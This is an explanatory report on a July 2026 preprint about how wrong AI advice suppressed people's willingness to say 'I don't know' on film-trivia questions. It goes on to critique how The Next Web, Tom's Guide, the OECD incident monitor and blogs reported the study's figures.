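# How the media and the public received the July 2026 study on AI advice and false confidence

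## What the July 2026 study did and found

In July 2026, Chiara Marcoccia of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome and Valerio Capraro of the University of Milano-Bicocca released a preprint, a research paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. They studied whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI model can give them an answer. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, participants who had access to an AI model's answers almost never declined to answer a question. In the experiments that scored answers, they got fewer right than people working without AI, and in the one experiment that asked about confidence, they felt far more confident. The AI's answers were nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions that the model could not handle.

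Research on advice usually examines whether people follow it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro instead tested whether the mere availability of an AI answer changes whether people answer a question at all. Their main outcome was declining to answer, which they call "judgment suspension". The measure is based on an old idea in the psychology of memory, that people have some sense of how likely their best answer is to be right and give it only if that sense reaches a threshold. Otherwise they say "I don't know". An AI answer could therefore raise the rate of answering in two ways, by making people feel surer or by making them willing to answer while less sure.

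The July 2026 study relates its work to an idea from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, starts from the division of thought into quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and adds a System 3 for reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI model. Their theory predicts "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and let it override both their intuition and their deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the evidence comes from three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials. Cognitive surrender differs from judgment suspension, which concerns whether a person gives an answer at all rather than whose answer they give.

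### The questions and the advice

Every participant in all five experiments faced the same six questions, each about a small detail in a film:

- the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*
- Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*
- the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*
- the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*
- the color of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's animated *Momo*
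- the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*

The authors wanted questions that most people would find hard and that would make a language model hallucinate, that is, present a false statement as fact. They marked the answers leniently. For example, they accepted "a car" for Monica's blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, and green, brown or blue for the turtle.

The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by the company StepFun. In its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun describes a model built for mathematics, coding and long tasks with software tools, and claims results comparable to those of much better-known systems. But the base version, before its later rounds of training, scored only 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, though StepFun presents that as a good score for a model of this size. Marcoccia and colleagues say they chose the model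 because it was easy to embed in Qualtrics, their survey software, and not for its errors. They never showed participants its name. The advice was wrong because of the questions they chose, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude got several of them right when the researchers tried them in July.

Some of the advice was wrong but included a lot of specific detail. For the question about the pirate ship, the three answers that the authors recorded and reused were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The right answer is a sea monster or a griffin. One answer about Monica's car had the actress Monica Bellucci driving an Alfa Romeo. Other answers gave a monkey, a falcon and a dove in place of Asenath's cat.

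The researchers used bad advice on purpose. If the AI had usually been right, people who would have said "I don't know" on their own would have had a good answer to pass on, and a fall in judgment suspension would have meant only that they were relying on a reliable tool. With wrong advice, extra answers bring no extra accuracy, so the researchers argue that the fall cannot be sensible delegation. However, participants could seldom have known that the advice was bad and may well have followed it in good faith.

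### Five experiments

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and offered a base fee of £0.30. From the second experiment on, they admitted only people based in the United States who had not taken part before. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to an AI condition or to a baseline group, which answered without AI advice.

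Study 1a had 314 participants. For each question, those in the AI condition could select an option on the page to consult Step 3.5 Flash. The survey software then sent the model the question live, with an instruction to answer briefly, and showed the reply. Participants then typed their own answer. Consulting the model was optional, so the study compares people who had access to AI, however much they used it, with people who did not.

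Live queries to the model sometimes failed or were slow, so Study 1b, with 310 participants, used saved replies instead. Anyone who asked for advice saw one of three replies, chosen at random, that the model had given to the same question during Study 1a. The experiment was otherwise the same as Study 1a. It is the only direct replication among the five experiments, and the same team ran it with the same questions.

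Study 2 was larger, with 812 participants, and added financial stakes and a confidence rating. Half the participants in each group gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. After every question, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were of their answer.

For Study 3, with 843 participants, the researchers dropped the confidence ratings and put a reminder of the payment rule next to every question so that participants playing for money would not forget it. Study 4, with 853 participants, kept the reminders but no longer let participants choose whether to see advice. One of the recorded replies appeared next to each question, much as an AI summary appears above search results.

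Two of the authors sorted all the responses by hand. They counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as judgment suspension, and any real attempt, even one as tentative as "green?", as an answer. The two agreed almost completely. They had also planned to check their work with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the plan because both models proved unreliable.

### What happened to "I don't know"

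The table gives group averages in percent, except for confidence, which is on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy, which the authors call "correctness", is the share of all six questions that a participant answered correctly, so a declined question counts as not correct. Studies 1a and 1b measured only judgment suspension.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Accuracy, no AI | Accuracy, AI | Confidence, no AI | Confidence, AI |
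|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | no | 35.7 | 6.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Study 1b | no | 43.6 | 2.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Study 2 | no | 17.3 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Study 2 | yes | 21.1 | 1.8 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Study 3 | no | 31.7 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 10.5 | – | – |
| Study 3 | yes | 40.7 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 16.0 | – | – |
| Study 4 | no | 34.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 7.2 | – | – |
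| Study 4 | yes | 39.3 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 14.3 | – | – |

The fall in judgment suspension is large in every row, and about as large in Study 4, where the advice simply appeared, as in Study 3, where people had to ask for it. Without stakes, participants in Study 4 declined only 1.2% of the questions. Their reluctance to decline can't have come from having asked for the advice. In the first four experiments it may have, since few people would request an answer and then type "I don't know".

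The share of questions people declined to answer varied more between experiments without AI than with it. People without AI declined 43.6% of the questions in Study 1b and 17.3% in Study 2, though the questions were the same and no money was involved in either. Unlike Study 1b, Study 2 asked "How confident are you about your answer?" after each question. This may have nudged people to give an answer, but the design can't establish whether it did. Overall, people without AI declined between a sixth and nearly half of the questions, while people with AI declined hardly any.

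In the conditions without stakes, pooled over Studies 2 to 4, the baseline groups answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and the AI groups 9.2%. The AI groups' fewer refusals do not explain the gap, because declined questions already count against the baseline groups. In Study 4, the average participant with AI and no stakes attempted about two more of the six questions than the average participant without AI, but got about 1.2 fewer right. The authors conclude that the wrong advice must have turned some answers that would have been right into errors, and it is hard to see another explanation.

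The recorded advice allows a rough estimate, which is not the authors' own, of how closely people followed it. There were 18 recorded replies, three to a question. By the authors' answer key, only one is plainly right, a reply that says the turtle is green. Another describes the *Bend It Like Beckham* uniform as white with dark blue trim, and anyone who shortened that to "white" would have scored a point. A participant who copied every suggestion would thus get between 6% and 11% of the questions right on average. The AI groups without stakes got between 7.2% and 10.5%, which is close to what copying would give, though these averages could have arisen in other ways.

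### What happened to confidence

Only Study 2 measured confidence, so every claim about false confidence in this research rests on the 799 people who gave usable ratings in that experiment. Among participants who did not play for money, mean confidence was 29.6 in the baseline group and 75.9 in the AI group, about two and a half times as high. The preprint's abstract reports that confidence nearly doubled, which better fits the participants who played for money (37.7 against 73.5). The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines falls from 44% to 3% and from 27% to 9% with a rise from 30% to 76%, which come from Study 1b, the pooled Studies 2 to 4 and Study 2, respectively.

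The more telling comparison is between confidence and accuracy. Psychologists call the match between the two calibration: a well-calibrated person who feels 30% sure turns out to be right about 30% of the time. The baseline group in Study 2 did well by this standard, at least on average, with a mean confidence of 29.6 and an accuracy of 27.6%. In the AI group the corresponding figures were 75.9 and 10.0%. (Matching averages do not prove good calibration question by question, since someone can be too sure of one answer and too unsure of the next.)

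Participants rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined, and it is not clear what a rating means next to the answer "I don't know". Some people may have entered zero for these questions, which would lower the baseline group's average without reflecting confidence in the answers they did give. The effect cannot be large, though. The baseline group declined 17.3% of the questions, and if all of those had been rated zero, mean confidence on the remaining answers would still have been only about 36, less than half the figure for the AI group.

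### Money, and the prediction that failed

The authors registered a prediction in advance for Studies 2, 3 and 4, which guards against choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. They expected people to decline to answer more often when a wrong answer cost them 10 cents. They also expected AI to weaken this effect, because a person with an answer already on the screen would be less influenced by the possible loss than a person without one.

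None of the three tests supported the prediction that stakes would have a smaller effect when AI was available than when it was not, which would appear as a negative interaction between AI and stakes. The interaction estimates were −3.4, −2.8 and +1.2 percentage points, none of them distinguishable from zero. In Study 3, for example, stakes raised judgment suspension by 9 points in the baseline group and by 6 points in the AI group.

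It is unclear how much to read into the failure to find that AI weakened the effect of stakes. Each of these experiments had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting what statisticians consider a small interaction. But without AI, stakes raised judgment suspension by only 4 to 9 points, and that rise was statistically clear only in Study 3, so AI had little effect to weaken. The margin of error on the Study 3 interaction estimate runs from about −11 to +5 points, which includes the possibility that AI eliminated the effect of stakes. The results within the AI groups are stronger evidence against that possibility, because in both Study 3 and Study 4 these groups suspended judgment about 6 points more often when money was at stake, up from under 2%.

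In Study 2, participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those without. People with AI also answered more accurately in all three experiments when they stood to lose money: accuracy rose from 10.0% to 17.3%, from 10.5% to 16.0% and from 7.2% to 14.3%. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes made no difference to accuracy in the baseline groups, so the gain there was specific to people who had advice to override. (One sentence in the paper's account of Study 4 attributes the gain to people without AI, but the paper's figures and the summary of Studies 2 to 4 directly after that sentence show the gain among people with AI.) People with AI overrode the model a little more when they could lose money, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 75.9 to 73.5.

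The researchers take this as a sign that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their capacity to do so, since a few cents restored some of their accuracy. That seems a fair reading of the direction of the result, but the recovery was small. With money at stake, the AI groups still got only about 50 to 60% as many answers right as the baseline groups. The researchers also did not record whether people looked answers up elsewhere, so some of the recovered accuracy could have come from a search engine. The flat baseline results in Studies 3 and 4 count somewhat against this, because people without AI had the same reason to search and did not improve.

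The payment rule lets us calculate how much money people lose by declining too rarely. Someone who believes their answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents by answering, or 20*p* − 10. This is positive only when *p* is above one half, so a person who feels less than 50% sure should say "I don't know" and keep their money.

In Study 3 with stakes, participants without AI got 26.9% of the questions right, declined 40.7% and got 32.4% wrong. Their average result per question was therefore 10 × (0.269 − 0.324) cents, a loss of about half a cent, or roughly 3 cents over six questions. With AI, participants got 16.0% right, declined 7.8% and got 76.2% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents per question and 36 cents over the six, nearly the whole base fee. These losses are this report's own calculations from the paper's tables. Participants who typed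 "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing, a better result than the average in either group.

Most of the difference comes from the answers people chose to give. The baseline group was right on about 45% of the questions it attempted, just short of the break-even point, while the AI group was right on about 17%. Confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest that answering did not feel like a bad bet. Participants in that study who had stakes and AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, and under the payment rule it makes sense to answer at that level of certainty.

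### How the authors explain it

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro suggest that people need less certainty before responding when they have a fluent answer in front of them. On this account, the content of the advice matters less than the presence of a finished, well-phrased answer. In their view, people stop searching their memory, the doubt that would normally hold them back never builds up, and they commit to an answer. They link this to what Quattrociocchi and others have called "epistemia", the habit of accepting what an AI model produces because it sounds plausible, without checking it. They add that a language model has to produce some output and does not suspend judgment, so people who delegate to one may take over that lack of restraint. None of the five experiments tests this last suggestion.

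The result surprised the researchers because people usually take too little advice. In the research they cite, people who hear someone else's estimate move about a third of the way toward it, even when moving further would make them more accurate. Another study from Capraro's university fits this pattern. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, participants improved after receiving advice, but by less than they could have, because they gave their own judgment too much weight and tended to think that an adviser who knew more in general was wrong in this case. On the film questions, people did the reverse and adopted advice that was worse than their own guesses.

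The paper also argues that advice contradicting what a person already believes is a conflicting cue, which normally lowers confidence and makes people more inclined to hold back, yet in this study confidence rose. This argument depends on participants having beliefs for the advice to contradict, and many may have had few. Most Americans, for example, probably had no view on what Monica drives in an Italian comedy. Someone with no belief who reads that the car is a Fiat 500 has, as far as they can tell, received information, and so feels surer. The argument applies better to questions that people would have answered correctly on their own, and the accuracy figures show that there were some of those.

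The researchers also connect the results to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation against other evidence. Earlier experiments found that people follow such systems less blindly when they are accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. The payment rule did something similar on a small scale. In research on search engines, people who had just looked things up online also overrated how well they could explain them, as though the internet's knowledge were their own. The researchers suspect that AI answers carry more of this risk than search does, because a search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot typically gives one answer.

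The authors acknowledge that these results don't identify the mechanism. People might suspend judgment far less often because they trust the AI, because a ready answer makes committing feel easy, or because fluent text makes them less aware of their own doubt. Each cause would call for a different remedy. If the cause is trust, teaching people how and when language models fail might help, and the authors suggest testing this. It would do much less for someone who doesn't trust the answer but types it in anyway because it is there.

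### The limits they name

All the evidence comes from questions about films. The authors see no reason why the effect should be confined to films, since the mechanism they propose depends on how available and fluent an answer is, not on its subject. They note that the effect appeared for both well-known and obscure films. That is some evidence about familiarity, but little about questions whose answers matter to people. Participants in these experiments had no stake in the answers beyond 10 cents in some of the conditions.

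The stakes were small, and the researchers say they do not know whether larger sums, or a threat to someone's reputation, would bring judgment suspension closer to its baseline level. In Study 2, where the rule appeared once at the start, money had almost no effect on how often people with AI declined to answer. It had a modest effect in Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder appeared on every question. The visibility of the cost may matter as much as its size, though the researchers did not set out to compare the two.

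The largest gap in the study's design is that the researchers did not test advice that is usually right. They call it an open question whether judgment suspension would fall as far in that case. It might, since participants had little means of telling good advice from bad. But if the model had got most of the six questions right, people who replaced "I don't know" with its answer would have ended up more accurate than the baseline group, and they would have made money under the payment rule of Studies 2 to 4.

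## The Next Web's headline: "three times less accurate but twice as confident"

The press began covering the study on 19 July 2026, ten days after the date on the sample chatbot answers in the preprint's supplement. That afternoon The Next Web, a technology news site, published an article by Ana Maria Constantin with the headline "AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident". The figures come from several experiments, but they soon appeared elsewhere as if they described one. Some readers also had a more basic doubt about whether the study had found anything more than people repeating a machine's false answers.

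### Who reported it first

The Register, a British technology news site, covered the study on the same day under the headline "Using AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know something". It is unclear which of the two articles came first, but there are signs that the most repeated quotation from Capraro first appeared in The Register. TechRadar's *For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important* (2026), published on 20 July, takes its headline from a remark by Capraro that is not in the preprint, and credits The Register at the end. The Next Web prints the same remark without crediting another outlet.

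The nocode.tech post *AI Advice Made People 3x Less Accurate and 2x More Confident*, on a blog for people who build software without writing code, has the same figures as The Next Web but punctuates Capraro's remark as TechRadar does. This also hints at another text behind both, but none of this is proof, since Capraro may have spoken to both outlets or sent them the same statement. By the morning of 20 July, the story had also appeared in Spanish, in RedUSERS's *Con las IA es más difícil decir "no lo se"* (2026) ("With AIs it is harder to say 'I don't know'").

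The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), dated 19 July, is an odder early account. It is an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries. An AI system writes the text, and the OECD asks readers not to report it as the organisation's official view. The entry classes the study as an "AI incident" that harmed people's mental or cognitive health. The label is strange because the researchers supplied wrong answers on purpose, and the worst result was a false belief about a turtle or the loss of 60 cents. The entry's statement that confidence "more than doubled" is, however, closer to the data than The Next Web's "twice as confident".

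### Where the numbers come from

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the numbers that Constantin uses, but they come from different groups of people. The last column of the table gives the equivalent results from Study 2, the only experiment that measured accuracy, confidence and how often people declined to answer together.

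| Figure in The Next Web | Where it comes from | Study 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", without and with AI: 44% to 3% | Study 1b | 17% to 1% |
| Accuracy, without and with AI: 27% to 9% | Studies 2 to 4 pooled, no stakes | 28% to 10% |
| Confidence, without and with AI: 30% to 76% | Study 2, no stakes | the same |
| "I don't know" with AI, unpaid and paid: 3% to 8% | apparently Study 1b and Study 3 | 1% to 2% |
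| Accuracy with AI, unpaid and paid: 9% to 16% | Studies 2 to 4 pooled; the 16% also fits Study 3 alone | 10% to 17% |

The 44% is the highest rate of declined questions in any group in the paper, and the fall to 3% is the largest in the five experiments. Across all five, the average for groups with no money at stake fell from 33% to 3% (our calculation), so "from about a third of the questions to almost none" would have been a fairer summary. Study 1b was still a defensible choice, because it was the cleaner of the first two experiments. In Study 1a, the live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests.

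Refusals fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b, but the researchers did not ask about confidence in that experiment or score its answers for accuracy. The rise in confidence from 30 to 76 came from different people in another experiment, where refusals fell by 16 percentage points rather than 41. The researchers suspect that the confidence question itself encouraged people to guess. If they are right, the 44% and the 30 could hardly have come from the same experiment, because asking about confidence would have lowered the refusal rate.

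Some readers also mistook the percentages for shares of people. In nocode.tech's retelling, three people out of a hundred were still willing to say "I don't know" and everyone else went with the AI. The researchers had averaged the share of the six questions that each participant declined. In Study 1b, people without AI declined about 2.6 questions each, while people with AI declined about one question for every six participants. The AI group's average would fit either a group in which 3% declined every question or one in which 15% declined a single question.

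### Twice as confident, or two and a half times

Constantin's headline follows a spoken summary by Capraro, who said that "the accuracy was only one third, but they were twice as confident". The confidence figures in the article don't match "twice as confident". Before rounding, they are 29.6 and 75.9, a ratio of 2.56. The study's discussion section has "roughly two and a half times", but its abstract has "nearly doubled".

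"Twice" does describe the participants who played for money, for whom the ratio was 1.95, but their accuracy fell to about half, not a third (from 33.4% to 17.3%). So the headline combines the accuracy result for unpaid participants with the confidence result for paid ones. "A third as accurate and two and a half times as confident" would have been roughly right for the unpaid groups, and "half as accurate and twice as confident" for the paid ones. The abstract has the same mismatch, so it is hard to blame Constantin.

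### Whether money "barely helped"

The article's subheading ends with the claim that "Monetary incentives barely helped". To support it, The Next Web reports that willingness to admit ignorance rose from 3% to 8%, but no single experiment found that rise. The 3% comes from Study 1b, and the only AI group that declined 8% of the questions was the paid one in Study 3. The unpaid AI group in Study 3 declined 1.7%, so the article slightly understates the effect of money. Its conclusion still holds, because the paid baseline group in Study 3 declined 41%.

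"Barely" is too strong a word for the change in accuracy. Averaged over Studies 2 to 4, people with AI were 18 percentage points less accurate than people without it when nothing was at stake, and 13 points less accurate when money was. These averages are again not the paper's own. Ten cents a question removed more than a quarter of the gap. One likely reason is that people consulted the model less. In Study 3 they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, against 5.3 when it was not.

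### Questions that "AI models typically fail"

The article also makes a mistake that matters more than any of this arithmetic. Constantin writes that the researchers used questions "where AI models typically fail", and gives the example of the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. But ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all answered that question correctly when the researchers tested them.

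Marcoccia and colleagues print one answer from each of these chatbots to each question, along with their marking key. By that key, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five of the six questions right, missing only Monica's car, and Claude got three right. Claude named the wrong Toyota for the car, which Marcoccia and colleagues count as a failure, although anyone who shortened the answer to "a Toyota" would have scored a point. These tallies are not from the paper, and one answer per question is a small sample. Still, the questions were hard for Step 3.5 Flash but mostly not for the chatbots people were likely to be using in July 2026.

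### Children and Google

Toward the end of the article, Capraro worries about children, who are growing up with these systems before they have learned to think critically. The worry may well be reasonable, but the experiments provide no evidence about it. The participants were adults recruited through Prolific, and the paper reports no comparison of younger and older people.

Constantin then turns to Google, which the article says had replaced links in its search results with confident AI-generated summaries. That week Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had called the design an "unacceptable risk" for students. Constantin leaves out Study 4, the experiment closest to this situation, in which the advice appeared without anyone asking for it and refusals fell from 34.5% to 1.2%. That study would have supported the comparison with Google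 better than the figures in the article, which come mostly from experiments in which people chose to ask.

Even with Study 4, the findings are hard to extend to Google. Participants saw a single short reply, which was nearly always false. The researchers did not measure how often search summaries are wrong or whether students open anything else on the page, and both affect whether a summary leaves a student better or worse informed.

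### The objection that wrong advice makes people wrong

According to nocode.tech, the story drew 323 points and 182 "largely horrified" comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Birchtree's blog post *Validate those AI answers, people* is calmer. It quotes The Next Web and accepts that the study is important, but objects that the researchers chose a model that would get things wrong and questions they knew it would get wrong. The study can therefore show whether people trust an AI when it errs, but not how often language models err.

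On the choice of model, the preprint's introduction supports this reading more than its methods section does. According to the methods section, Step 3.5 Flash was easy to embed in the survey. The introduction gives a different reason for using it, which was to isolate the effect of an answer that is "systematically unreliable".

How much of the accuracy result does the objection explain? Suppose that people follow the advice on a share *f* of the questions, and on the rest do as well as people without AI. If the advice is right with probability *q*, and people on their own are right with probability *b*, then their accuracy with AI is

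*f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

No matter how often people follow the advice, this is lower than *b* when *q* is lower than *b*, and higher when *q* is higher. Without stakes, *b* was 27.5%, so AI advice would have made participants more accurate if it had been right more than 27.5% of the time.

The recorded replies were right only 6% to 11% of the time, far below that, and the AI groups without stakes got 9.2% of the questions right. With these numbers, the formula gives an *f* of at least 83%, so participants in those groups followed most of the bad advice. For participants with money at stake, the same method gives 56% to 74%. These are rough calculations from the paper's tables and do not appear in the paper itself. They assume that people who ignored the advice did no better than the baseline group. If people mostly ignored it when they knew the answer, the true shares are higher.

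If participants had seen the replies that ChatGPT gave the researchers in July instead of Step 3.5 Flash's, anyone who copied them all would have answered five of the six questions correctly. That is 83%, three times the baseline group's accuracy, on the same questions and with the same lack of scrutiny. The mean confidence rating of 76 would have looked sensible, even a little low. The objection therefore seems to me correct about accuracy, and "three times less accurate" mostly reflects the advice that the researchers supplied.

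Birchtree also suggests giving people inaccurate blog posts written by humans and seeing how many get the answers wrong. The July study has no such group. It compares people who could see an AI's answer with people who could see no answer, so the results can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having any answer available. A simple test would be to show two groups the same 18 replies and tell one group that a film fan had written them. If both groups stopped saying "I don't know", the finding would be about how people treat written answers in general, and AI would matter mainly because it produces so many of them.

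### What the objection leaves standing

The authors' main finding is the near disappearance of "I don't know", and the poor quality of the advice does not make that trivial. Averaged over Studies 2 to 4 without stakes, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, declined 27.8% and got 44.7% wrong. People with AI got 9.2% right, declined 1.4% and got 89.4% wrong. Wrong answers therefore doubled. Of the 45 additional percentage points, about 26 correspond to the fall in refusals and 18 to the fall in right answers. In other words, more than half of the new errors took the place of an admission of ignorance. (This is a net account, also not the authors' own, and it does not follow individual people.)

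Someone who still holds the objection could answer that this reflects trust. A person who has just read that Monica drives a Fiat 500 no longer thinks "I don't know", just as they wouldn't after reading it in a newspaper. I find this fairly convincing for people who had no idea of their own. The study lists trust as one of three possible causes, and its data can't rule it out.

It is less convincing for people who would have been right. The Next Web reports that the AI led some people into errors they would not have made alone, and the tables let us estimate how often. Because people were assigned at random, the AI groups would have got about 27.5% right without the advice, but they got 9.2%. Even if the advice never helped anyone, two thirds of the answers that would have been right must have changed to something else. If the advice sometimes helped, as the reply about the green turtle probably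 did, the share is larger.

That sounds like people giving up what they knew, but the lenient marking leaves some doubt. A person who had seen none of the films could have scored three out of six by guessing "a car" for Monica, "green" for the turtle and "white" or "red" for the football uniform, and the baseline groups averaged under two. Many of the lost answers may have been such guesses, and dropping a guess of "green" is reasonable when a source states that the turtle is grey. Accuracy figures for each question would help, since hardly anyone would guess a crown braid for Agatha's hair without remembering it, but the paper's tables have only averages over all six.

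Constantin goes further than either reading allows when he writes that the availability of AI suppresses "the cognitive habit of recognising what you do not know". A habit lasts, but participants answered six questions in one sitting, and the researchers did not test them again afterwards without the AI. nocode.tech strengthens the claim by adding that the habit, once lost, does not return just because money is at stake, although in Studies 3 and 4 it partly returned when participants were offered ten cents.

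The practical disagreement between the two blogs is about whether people find out that they were wrong. Birchtree argues that language models are especially useful for programming because a mistake shows up at once, when the software doesn't do what it should. nocode.tech gives counterexamples, such as a privacy consent form that doesn't meet local law, or a login system that an attacker can hijack. Software with either fault can run for months without visible trouble. The film questions were similar, because participants couldn't see from the page that the pirate ship did not have a boar on its bow.

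### The cognitive surrender experiments

Constantin presents the July study as a sequel to Shaw and Nave's work at Wharton, and writes that their term "cognitive surrender" describes "the same phenomenon". Their experiments are useful here mainly because, unlike in the July study, the AI was sometimes right and a person could work out many of the answers.

Tangermann's article in the magazine Futurism, *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, describes the procedure. Participants answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult ChatGPT, which more than half of them did. Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether each of the chatbot's answers was right or wrong. In an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

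The second of these numbers is the source of The Next Web's claim that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. It covers only occasions when someone chose to use the chatbot, so it leaves out everyone who worked alone. It is also a share of occasions, not of people, although nocode.tech reports it as "roughly 80% of people". People had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, but it was limited. They rejected about 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so they were nearly three times as likely to reject an answer when it was wrong.

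Marcoccia and colleagues' summary of the other results says that participants who consulted a chatbot that gave wrong answers became less accurate but more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern. This helps support the July study's weakest result, the rise in confidence, which comes from one experiment with one set of film questions. Shaw and Nave also found a rise, using different questions and a much better-known chatbot.

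But Shaw and Nave did not count how often people said "I don't know", so their work is not evidence for the fall from 44% to 3%. The phrase "the same phenomenon" is therefore misleading. Someone who would have said "I don't know" and now types "a Fiat 500" had no conclusion of their own to override. Shaw and Nave also varied the quality of the advice, which the July study did not do, so neither study shows how the quality of advice affects how often people say "I don't know".

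*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, a post on the blog Werd I/O, notes that people in the Wharton experiments who scored high on tests of fluid reasoning were more likely to question the chatbot. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by finding the principle behind them. The post's explanation is that such people look for the logic behind an answer and notice when it is missing. That skill would have been of little use to participants in the July study, who could not have worked out by reasoning what pet Asenath keeps.

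## A Tom's Guide writer tests ChatGPT on herself

Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, read about the study and tried a version of it on herself. In *I put ChatGPT to the test*, she writes that the findings "hit a little too close to home" because she uses ChatGPT all the time for brainstorming and research. She wanted to know whether she had picked up the participants' habit.

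Caswell chose questions she expected to be difficult or easily mixed up. They covered obscure film trivia, older technology, historical details and images, and she invented one about greeting cards made of cockroaches. For each question, she guessed from memory, asked ChatGPT, and then compared both answers with sources she considered reliable.

The writer soon noticed that a confident reply from ChatGPT made her question her own guess, even when the guess turned out to be right. At one point she doubted a childhood memory and caught herself thinking, "Well, ChatGPT probably knows better". She now reads original sources instead of relying on an AI's summary, confirms statistics with a separate search, and checks quotations, dates and names against primary references. She says this takes a minute or two.

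These are sensible habits, and a minute or two with the preprint would have improved her account of the study.

### How her account differs from the paper

Caswell credits the experiment to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but the actual authors work in Paris, Rome and Milan, according to the first page of the preprint. She doesn't name them or the paper. On 21 July 2026, her online article still had the wrong institutions and no correction notice, though Tom's Guide may have fixed it since.

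She also writes that participants' accuracy "stagnated", when it actually fell by two thirds in the groups with no money at stake. This is the more serious mistake, because her readers would think that the advice made people overconfident but did no other harm.

Caswell also makes a smaller mistake about the rules, listing three separate options: answering alone, asking the AI, or saying "I don't know". Participants who had read the AI's reply could still type "I don't know", and in Study 4 the reply appeared without anyone asking. If people had had to choose between asking and declining, the rules would have caused some of the fall in refusals. But participants almost never declined after reading the reply, even though they were free to.

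Caswell says the researchers argue that the results point to automation bias, which she describes as trusting a computer's recommendation because it sounds confident. Marcoccia and colleagues discuss automation bias, but mainly to interpret the effect of money. Their main explanation is that a fluent answer makes people more willing to respond. They never varied how confident the advice sounded, so Caswell's remark that ChatGPT's confidence mattered almost as much as its information is her own impression, though it may be right.

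### Where the wrong credit may have come from

One possible source is a survey of knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked them how they think when they use AI on the job. Lee is at Carnegie Mellon and the other six authors are at Microsoft Research.

The survey shares little with the July experiments beyond its broad subject. Lee and colleagues recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. They said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own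 ability reported more.

All of this is self-reported. The survey had no questions with right or wrong answers and no comparison group without AI. It also can't show whether confidence in AI makes people less critical or whether people are confident in AI on tasks that need little critical thought.

Marcoccia and colleagues cite the survey in their introduction, and other coverage of AI and thinking often discusses such studies together, so Caswell could easily have credited the new paper to the wrong institutions. This is a guess that nothing in her article confirms. The two institutions have also worked together on other research about AI advice, including *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of veterinary radiologists. The rest of Caswell's summary mentions deliberately difficult questions and refusals "nearly half the time", which clearly describes the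 July study, so any mix-up probably affected only the credit.

### What her test can show

Caswell writes that the results weren't exactly what she expected, but she doesn't report them. She doesn't say how many questions she used, how many she or ChatGPT got right, or how often she changed her mind, and she gives no confidence ratings. She was the only participant and knew the hypothesis, so she was looking for the kind of doubt she then noticed. Her article is good evidence that an experienced user can have such a moment of doubt, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether it leads to wrong answers.

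The cockroach question instead tests whether ChatGPT goes along with a false premise, but Caswell doesn't describe ChatGPT's reply.

Her first step also changes the experiment. Participants in the July study did not have to answer before they saw the advice, and they could always decline. Caswell guessed every time, so she never said "I don't know", which is the behavior the researchers mainly set out to measure.

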